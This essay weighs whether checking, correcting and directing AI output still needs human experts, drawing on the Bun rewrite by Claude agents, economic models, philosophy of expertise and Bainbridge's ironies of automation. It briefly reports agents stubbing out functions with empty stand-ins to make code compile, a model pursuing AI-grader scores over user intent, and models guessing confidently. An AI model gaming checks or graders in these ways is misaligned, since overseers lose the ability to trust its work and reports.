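# Why checking AI may still need human experts: the argument and the objections

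## The argument and its premises

A recurring argument about AI and work is that human expertise becomes more valuable as AI systems improve. AI now produces much of the code, and some of the diagnoses and proofs, that only trained people used to produce. Someone still has to check and correct that output and tell the systems what to make. This takes expertise, which people acquire and keep by doing the work themselves. If AI takes over the work, that expertise becomes scarcer just as more depends on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same point about automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The main objection is that AI can also do the checking, in which case experts' skills may fade without much harm.

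### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once at the busiest point. In 11 days they turned 535,496 lines of Zig into a change that added more than a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a version of the model that the company had not yet released.)

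Nobody can read a million new lines closely in 11 days. What Sumner did instead comes down to three jobs.

Checking means finding out whether the work is right. Bun already had a test suite with over a million assertions, each a small statement about what the program should do. Two more copies of Claude also reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner spent the time on the checks themselves, watching whether the reviewers caught real differences between the old and new code, and confirming by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. Sumner also read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig.

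Correcting means fixing the problems that the checks find. At one stage Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, and they replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner changed the process rather than the functions, adding a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The behaviour stopped within hours.

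Directing means deciding what to make and to what standard. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner decided to convert the whole program at once, copying the old code's structure closely and leaving improvements for later. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. The decision to convert everything at once came from building the first version of Bun by hand, starting with a port of another tool from Go to Zig. That work left Sumner thinking that converting a program piece by piece creates a mess of temporary code.

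### The terms

In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides work into two functions. *Execution* is producing a first version, such as a draft report or a piece of code. *Evaluation* is judging whether the result is correct and fit for its use, as an auditor does with accounts. Checking is the main part of evaluation. Directing falls slightly outside both functions because it sets the standard for evaluating the work.

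Most jobs involve both execution and evaluation, and the line between them is blurry, so they are best treated as two ends of a scale. Gan used AI models to score 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much of each task is execution. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated well (0.81) with the average of four human coders' scores, but the coders disagreed a good deal with each other.

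*Domain judgment* is the ability to tell good work from bad in a particular field, including cases that no written rule covers. Sumner's suspicion of the long comments is a small example. A long comment breaks no rule of the Rust language, but an experienced programmer may take it as a sign that the code underneath is wrong. (Once Sumner had put the suspicion into words, AI reviewers could apply it, which matters for the dispute over premise 4 below.)

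*AI capital* is AI systems and the computers they run on, treated as an input to production alongside human work. In Bun's case, it was Claude and the machines that ran it. Sumner puts the cost of using Claude at about $165,000 at standard prices.

An input is a *complement* to another if more or better supply of the other makes it more valuable, as mechanics' labour becomes when people own more cars. It is a *substitute* if it becomes less valuable instead, as laundry workers' labour did when households bought washing machines. One person can have both kinds of skill. An engineer's speed at writing routine code is probably a substitute for AI capital, while the same engineer's ability to spot a bad design may be a complement.

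### Four premises and two conclusions

With those terms, the argument has four premises.

1. The output of capable AI still needs checking, correcting and directing.
2. Doing this well takes domain judgment.
3. Only practice of the work forms and sustains that judgment.
4. AI cannot supply the evaluation itself.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 support the first conclusion, that human skill complements AI capital. The second conclusion, which also relies on premise 3, is that because AI removes the practice, the skill shrinks unless people deliberately maintain it, and later generations inherit less of it.

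An example from Gan's model shows how the first conclusion is supposed to work. Suppose that computers can check 20% of some kind of work, and that experts have time to check half of the rest. The share that gets checked is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Now suppose AI doubles the volume of work while the number of experts stays the same. The experts can check only a quarter of the work that computers can't, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. Expert time has become scarcer relative to the work that needs it. Whether it also becomes better paid depends on whether anyone cares that 60% of the work goes unchecked. Economists have worked out more exact conditions for calling two inputs complements.

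The example also shows that the argument depends on premise 4. If computers can check all of the work, the checked share stays at 100% however much AI produces, and extra output creates no extra demand for experts.

For the second conclusion, Gan treats a person's skill at evaluation as a stock. Each period some of it decays, and the execution work that the person does adds to it. When AI takes over the execution, the skill still decays but less is added. Separately, if firms hire fewer beginners, the supply of senior evaluators holds steady until the missing beginners would have become senior, then falls. A shortage could therefore be years away while every current figure looks healthy. This delay also makes the prediction hard to test, and Gan says it remains untested. A search of US employment data found no early effect on workers of entry age, though those data do not capture hiring.

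One of the two conclusions can be true without the other. If premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false, experts will lose their judgment, but the loss will matter little, much like the loss of shorthand in most offices.

### Does AI output still need checking?

The length of the tasks that agents can finish no longer gives much support to premise 1. Bun is one of several examples. Anthropic says Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, used hundreds of agents to convert a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines of the software behind its Copilot assistant to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

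Both teams used several kinds of checks on the agents' work. Krieger's project had eight points where work had to pass a check before continuing, three rounds of hostile review and a final comparison with the original. GitHub used automated tests and human review, and split the work into 128 pull requests, proposed changes that others can inspect before they are added to the code.

The errors that got through are better evidence that companies need to check than the fact that they do. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) in the new Bun, and the team has since fixed them all. One came from a line that looks nearly identical in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the line in every build of the program, but the Rust compiler deletes it from the version that goes out to users. The line contained a call that a feature needed, so the feature worked in the test builds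 and broke in the release. Over a million assertions and two AI reviewers per change had not caught the error.

Rejected work provides similar but slightly weaker evidence. Microsoft reports that over ten months a coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository of .NET, its software platform, and that the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. Some of the others may have been unfinished or unwanted, so reviewers rejected at most 39% as faulty.

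AI models also tend to guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a scoring system that penalizes a wrong answer more than declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which the firm published three weeks earlier, reported far better rates for Google's models.

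| Model | Developer | Guessed, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October 2026 |

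These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so it gave a wrong answer to about 5% of the whole test and declined to answer about 37%. Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and it still guessed on most of what it did not know.

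Guessing creates work for a checker because a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. The amount of work varies more than tenfold between leading models, and it changes quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The test covers only factual recall, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent's code is wrong. Its results support premise 1 only for late 2026, and more for some models than others, and they give no reason to think that the checker has to be human.

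There is other evidence that AI models need human direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, adds that the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the person had in mind. This is one reviewer's verdict on one model, and Mowshowitz remarks that people had thought such problems were over. Skilled users of other models also direct the work themselves. Andreas Kling of the Ladybird browser project, who used AI agents to move part of its JavaScript engine to Rust, called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kling decided what to convert, and started with parts that were fairly self-contained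 and already had extensive tests.

### Where people disagree

Few people would dispute premise 1 for the systems of late 2026, though many would disagree about how long it will stay true. Premise 2 attracts less criticism, except on questions a computer can settle by itself. The serious disagreement is over premises 3 and 4.

The difficulty with premise 3 is the word "only". It is easy to accept that doing the work is the usual way to learn to judge it, but much harder to show that there is no other way, such as studying finished work and its faults. It is also unclear how fast judgment fades in someone who already has it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats skill loss from generative AI as an open question. As evidence of skill loss, it cites a study of colonoscopy in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of unassisted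 examinations after AI had become routine. Other researchers have challenged that study on several grounds. As evidence against skill loss, the paper cites reviews of dozens of classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills.

The Bun rewrite itself offers evidence against premise 4. In one change, the new code handed a block of memory to another part of the program and then released it too early, so that the program would have released the same block twice. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer that saw only the change found the fault and explained it. If a human colleague had done that, we would call it domain judgment. In mathematics, computers can now check some long proofs step by step, without any judgment at that stage. A defender of premise 4 can answer that Sumner designed the review, watched whether it worked and supplied the rule about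 long comments. The objector will ask why AI could not take over those tasks next.

Gan's model assumes that some share of evaluation stays with people at any level of AI capability. Gan's reason is that certification, liability and the ownership of a judgment are "not fully delegable". This reason concerns responsibility and does not imply that AI judges poorly. A law that requires a human signature guarantees work for someone who signs, but the signer may not need to know much, since a person who is liable for a decision could either study the work closely or pay for a second AI's opinion. If responsibility is all that keeps people in the process, the first conclusion holds for human signatures but may fail for human skill.

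## Whether judging work requires being able to do it

Premise 2 is that judging AI's work takes domain judgment. People who can't cook send back bad food, so the most extreme version of this premise, that only someone who can do a job can tell whether it was done well, can't be true of all work. But those diners can't tell from the taste whether the kitchen kept the chicken cold enough, while someone trained in food safety could find out by looking in the fridge. The plausibility of premise 2 depends on how much of AI's work has flaws that only someone with such training would find.

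### Plato's doctor

The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927. In it, the politician Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates questions how useful this would be. He imagines someone who has this knowledge but has never studied medicine, and who meets a man claiming to be a doctor. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. To test the man, this person must find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly, and nobody can do either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that a person can recognise only a "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

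People who can't tell a doctor from a pretender don't know whom to trust with medicine. In the dialogue, this undermines the hope that Critias's kind of knowledge would make possible a state without mistakes, where people did what they understood and left everything else to those who understood it. There may also be a joke here. Early in the dialogue, Critias tells Charmides, as a ruse, that Socrates is a doctor. The commentary *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)* points out that, by this reasoning, Critias could not have known whether that was true.

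Socrates does leave a smaller role for general knowledge about knowledge. Someone who has it will examine other people more reliably, but only on subjects the examiner has also learned. Training in statistics may work like this today, making a doctor a better judge of diagnoses without qualifying a statistician to judge them alone.

The argument has a gap, though, because Socrates considers what the doctor says and does but not what happens to the patients. Someone who knows no medicine can still notice that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's.

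### Choosing an expert without being one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a harder version of Plato's question, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree and has no opinions in the field worth relying on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The most obvious evidence is the experts' own arguments, but these rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. The novice also can't tell how well those statements support the conclusion, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a real sign of greater knowledge, though a delicate one, because a well-coached witness can give the same impression. It is even less reliable for judging the work of AI models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

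The novice can also ask how many other experts agree. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it. On learning that X believes H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H),

which is how much likelier X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. On learning that Y agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

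P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the numerator and denominator of this second fraction both equal 1, so agreement from Y, or from a thousand disciples like Y, adds no further evidence that X is right. The same is true of followers who agree with X only 40% of the time, as long as they are no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

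Suppose, for illustration, that half of all reports are sound, and that a checker passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. A pass then raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to 75%. A pass from a second, independent checker of the same quality raises it to 90%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 75%. This problem is usually called *correlated errors*, and it matters a great deal when both checkers are AI models.

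Credentials, a third kind of evidence, show that established people in a field were satisfied with the holder, so they are no more reliable than the field itself. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrable expertise.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman mentions a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence helps little when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias.

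Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they also fill the gap in Plato's argument. Some statements that only experts can judge at first can be checked by anyone later. In 2000, only astronomers could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Likewise, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell that the machine works again after a repair. Someone who keeps getting such things right, out of a huge number of possible answers, probably knows something. But the record is hard to get. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right before.

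Records of this kind may be easier to collect for AI than for people, since a hospital can run the same model on thousands of old cases. The old cases have to resemble the new ones, though, and deciding whether they do takes some knowledge of medicine. A track record also only shows how often a source is right. Suppose a model gets 95 diagnoses out of 100 right. A manager with no medical training could learn this from the records and sensibly decide to use the model, but wouldn't know which five diagnoses were wrong. Goldman's evidence helps people decide whom to believe, but premise 2 is mostly about identifying the individual errors.

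### Grading grammar without knowing grammar

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that in many fields people use the same skills to do good work and to recognise it. People who don't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when someone else does.

Kruger and Dunning gave students at Cornell University tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they thought they had done compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This finding made the paper famous, but critics have attacked it. If all students guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, whatever their score, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 20, even though no group had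 more insight than another. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) applied methods that avoid this problem to 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence. They found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately, and concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

A less famous part of the study is more relevant here because it tested how well students judged other people's work. A few weeks after the grammar test, 36 students from the top and bottom quarters came back, and each graded five tests that other students had taken. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The criticism of the self-estimates doesn't apply to this result. If anything, noise in the original test would have made the two groups more alike in ability than their scores suggested, and so narrowed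 the gap in grading accuracy.

This is still only one small comparison. The weak students' grades had some relation to the work's actual quality, and with an answer key they would probably have graded almost as well as the strong students. The result supports premise 2 where no key exists. It does not show that a good judge has to be a good performer, because the experiment included nobody who knew grammar well but wrote badly.

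### Judges who do not practise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners and can have it without being able to do the work.

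The sociologist Collins, for example, had by 2006 spent more than thirty years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. To test the knowledge gained this way, Collins, Evans and colleagues adapted the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field each answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

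The same group asked colour-blind people to pretend they could see colours normally, and judges with normal vision mostly failed to catch them. Judges with perfect pitch easily caught people who only pretended to have it. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to experience, since colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few people grow up around others with perfect pitch.

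These experiments test how well someone can talk about a field. A person could answer a physicist's questions well and still miss a fault in a detector or a mistake in a calculation. The gravitational-wave test also involved only one sociologist, who was unusually well prepared. *Impure Science* (1996), Steven Epstein's history of AIDS research, offers better evidence about judging actual work. Activists with little or no scientific training learned the language of virology and clinical trials, then criticised how researchers designed the trials. For example, they objected to rules that excluded patients who took other medicines. Researchers came to accept many of their criticisms. The activists could not have run a trial, though many of them knew things about living with the disease and its treatments that the researchers didn't.

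Goldman's definition of an expert leaves some room for people who can judge work they can't do themselves. In the strong sense, an expert knows many truths about a field's main questions and can apply them to new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert may be someone who thoroughly knows the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it.

If people can judge well without practising, premise 3 looks weaker, since practice would not be the only source of judgment. But Collins and Evans's account also suggests that this expertise depends on continued conversation with people who do the work. Fields change, so someone who stops talking to practitioners will gradually fall out of date. Collins could manage without doing physics because hundreds of other people were doing it. If AI did nearly all the work in a field and the remaining people only discussed it, they would have few practitioners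 to learn from. Conversation with AI systems might serve the same purpose, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

Some work needs no expert to check it. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number that RSA Laboratories had published as a challenge. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

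Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both factors in full, and an ordinary computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. A reader can even begin the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. A wrong pair of large primes would pass this little test only about once in 400 tries. (The multiplication doesn't confirm that both factors are prime, but computers can test that quickly too.)

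Someone who checks the result by multiplying the factors doesn't need to know how the software works or trust Weis or Claude. Interpreting the result does take expertise. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that non-quantum computers still can't factor RSA-2048, a much longer number, and multiplication can't confirm that judgment.

Courses on differential equations also often teach methods without explaining why they work, but a student can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. A blog post on such cases, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), adds that an unreliable AI system can be acceptable if checking its answers is much easier than finding them.

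But much work is not like this. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of work that is easier to check than to do, about as hard, and harder. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is healthy takes years, though proposing it takes a moment. Wei also lists a website like Instagram, which took engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. That depends on what "working" covers, since a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

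Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and a computer with good test cases can check a program in seconds. Writing the key or the tests usually takes domain judgment, so expertise is still necessary. But it is needed earlier, and less of it is needed, because people can use one key to mark any number of answers. This weakens the inference from premise 2 that demand for experts must grow with the volume of AI's work.

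Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best on tasks where everybody agrees what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions at once, within seconds and with little error. It also helps if the check can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them. If Wei is right, AI will tend to be strongest where checking takes the least expertise, so the outputs that most need a careful check would come disproportionately from work that is hard to check.

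The general form of the question is an open problem in computer science, P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within such a time. For example, "does this number have a factor below one million?" is in NP, because the factor itself is the evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. Most researchers believe this is false. In November 2026 a research version of Claude proved that two related algebraic classes, VP and VNP, are different, but P versus NP was still open in early December, as Eisele notes.

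People sometimes cite the belief that P and NP differ as evidence that checking is generally easier than doing. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objects that this is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief is only that when checking is easy, it is often easier than solving. Outside NP, checking can be harder than doing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

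How hard a claim is to check depends on the evidence that comes with it. The RSA numbers are an example. RSA Laboratories made RSA-896 by multiplying two primes, which is easy. Until September 2026, outsiders had no practical way to confirm that it was the product of exactly two primes except by finding them. Once the factors were public, anyone could confirm it.

This suggests a reply to Wentworth. The person who orders a program can insist on one that obviously stops, or on a proof that it does, and reject anything else. Similarly, a security hole may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, so a non-expert could get a lot of help from an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work. I think this reply is right about single faults but doesn't go far enough, because confirming ten reported holes doesn't rule out an eleventh. Checkers usually want to know that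 nothing important is wrong, which is hardest to establish when whoever made the work has a reason to hide its faults.

### Which work takes an expert to judge

Parts of a legal brief are easy to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, one side cited precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and the other side's lawyers discovered this when they tried to look them up. A clerk with access to a legal database could have done the same. It takes more knowledge to judge whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. It takes even more to notice that the brief leaves out the best argument, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

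A diagnosis is harder to check because, although a biopsy sometimes settles whether it was right, often nothing does. A patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis, because many illnesses pass without treatment, or die after a correct one. Over hundreds of patients these cases tend to average out, and a track record becomes informative. Plato's argument holds up well for a single patient, because the checker has to know which other illnesses would fit the symptoms and which would be dangerous to miss.

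A research design can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a study of the bison and broccoli diet compares people who chose the diet with people who didn't. If the dieters also exercise more and smoke less, the study will produce a plausible result that has little to do with the diet. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem. The checker has to think of the other explanation, though the AIDS activists' case suggests that the checker need not be a professional researcher.

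| What the work is like | Who can judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It comes with evidence that settles the question | Anyone | The factors of RSA-896 |
| Someone has already written down the right answers | Anyone with the key | A grammar test |
| Failure shows soon and does little harm | The user, afterwards | A repaired air conditioner |
| Results are noisy, but there are many similar cases | A novice can judge the source, but only an expert the single case | A diagnosis |
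| The main risk is something missing or a hidden flaw | Someone who knows the field well, though perhaps not a practitioner | A legal brief or a research design |

Most real jobs belong in several rows, as the brief does, and a job can move up the table if someone supplies better evidence or writes a better key. Premise 2 is strongest in the last two rows, but even there, judging the work requires knowledge of the field more than the ability to do the work.

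Experts may also be worse at such judgments than premise 2 implies. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. A lawyer's advantage in spotting a misused precedent is hard to doubt, but that is a different task from judging under uncertainty. The last two rows do involve a lot of uncertainty, so experts' advantage may be least certain in the work that most seems to need them.

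## The ironies of automation

When judging work requires knowledge of a field, people have mostly gained that knowledge by doing the work or talking to those who do it. Premise 3 implies that this knowledge fades when people stop practicing. Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and power stations long before AI could write code, and much of the later discussion goes back to one five-page paper, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what people might expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. She based her argument on other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, and on what psychologists then knew about skill and memory, rather than on a new experiment.

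### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over or calls someone when it goes wrong.

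Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it gets there smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the process swings around the target. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. They can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over only when something is already wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

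Working out what has gone wrong requires knowledge, and Bainbridge makes two claims about knowledge that bear directly on premise 3. The first is that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often. She asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have ignored since. The second is that people develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by applying that knowledge and seeing whether it works. Students who are taught it only in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it.

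She then mentions "some concern" that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them. Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. If this concern is right, a newly automated plant looks safer than it will be once its first operators retire.

Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and half-made decisions, which are more useful in a crisis than the raw readings. An operator who has only been monitoring and suddenly has to act doesn't have them.

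Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950 and says that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concludes that people can't monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

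Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, though, so the training has to teach general strategies. A plant with frequent alarms gives its operators practice as part of the job, while one that almost never fails gives them none. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. (At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.)

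### The impossible task

People often cite Bainbridge in defence of human skill, but one passage in the paper also counts against human checking. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge gives two reasons why the operator may not be able to do this.

A computer that follows fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and take more variables into account, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, at what Bainbridge calls a "meta-level".

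The other reason would apply even if the operator had unlimited time. If the company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for certain decisions, it has no clear way to decide which to believe when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

An operator who overrules a more accurate computer whenever they disagree can make the decisions less accurate. Suppose a computer gets 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, an operator gets 900 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree 116 times, and the computer would be right in 98 of those cases. Overruling the computer every time would cut accuracy from 98% to 90%. If practice raised the operator's score to 950, overruling every time would still cut accuracy to 95%.

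But those 116 disagreements include 18 of the computer's 20 errors. If the company can settle them another way, such as with a laboratory test, the operator's skill is useful for choosing which cases to test, even when the operator's verdict isn't useful. Practice helps here too, because the better operator disagrees only 68 times, and those cases include 19 of the 20 errors.

The argument also assumes that the operator checks a decision by making it again. That isn't true of RSA-896, whose factors nobody could have found by hand but anyone can check by multiplying them. The reason for using a machine matters too. For the Bun rewrite, human judgment was good enough but slow. The operator's task becomes impossible more often as AI overtakes the best people in a field, unless the AI's answers come with evidence that others can check.

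Bainbridge's remedy is to have the computer use methods and work at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this gives up some of the efficiency of automating. She also remarks that if a computer can work out what the readings should be, it should be able to do the monitoring too, which is close to the main objection to premise 4. She replies by asking how the operator would then know that the computer was working.

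### Out of the loop

Engineers call the cycle of observing, deciding and acting a control loop, and an operator who only watches is "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely happened because people had switched from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

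*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment in which 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the student or the computer watched the screen, thought of options, chose one and carried it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute.

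The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions but left the strategy to them, and with fewer when it also helped with strategy. But they let the most boxes through when they had no automation, so the experiment doesn't support doing everything by hand. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, report that people recovered worse from a failure if they had no part in carrying out the task. The general idea that a middle level of automation is best has less support. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, only a few studies had tested it systematically, with mixed results.

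Nobody loses much skill in four ten-minute trials, so these experiments don't show that automation destroys skill, although they are sometimes taken as evidence that it does. The students could lose their understanding of the situation in that time, but that is easier to regain than skill.

### Accidents and accident rates

In a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's predictions with real accidents. In one, on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, the captain and staff captain had put the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the second mate took manual control and made the swings worse, much as Bainbridge had said an unprepared operator might. The ship leaned 24 degrees,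 injuring 298 people.

In another case, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine on its way to San Francisco. The autopilot steered against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and switched itself off, and the plane went into a spiralling dive before the crew regained control and landed. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it.

One irony Strauch adds is that automation can hide a lack of skill. The captain of a plane that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations and had trouble with instrument approaches, in which pilots rely on instruments to line up with the runway. A colleague said the captain usually let the autopilot fly them. This worked until a flight in snow, when the captain watched the flight path and let the airspeed, which the autopilot didn't control, fall too low. An organisation that uses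 AI has the same difficulty, because it can't tell from good results whether its reviewers could have spotted bad ones.

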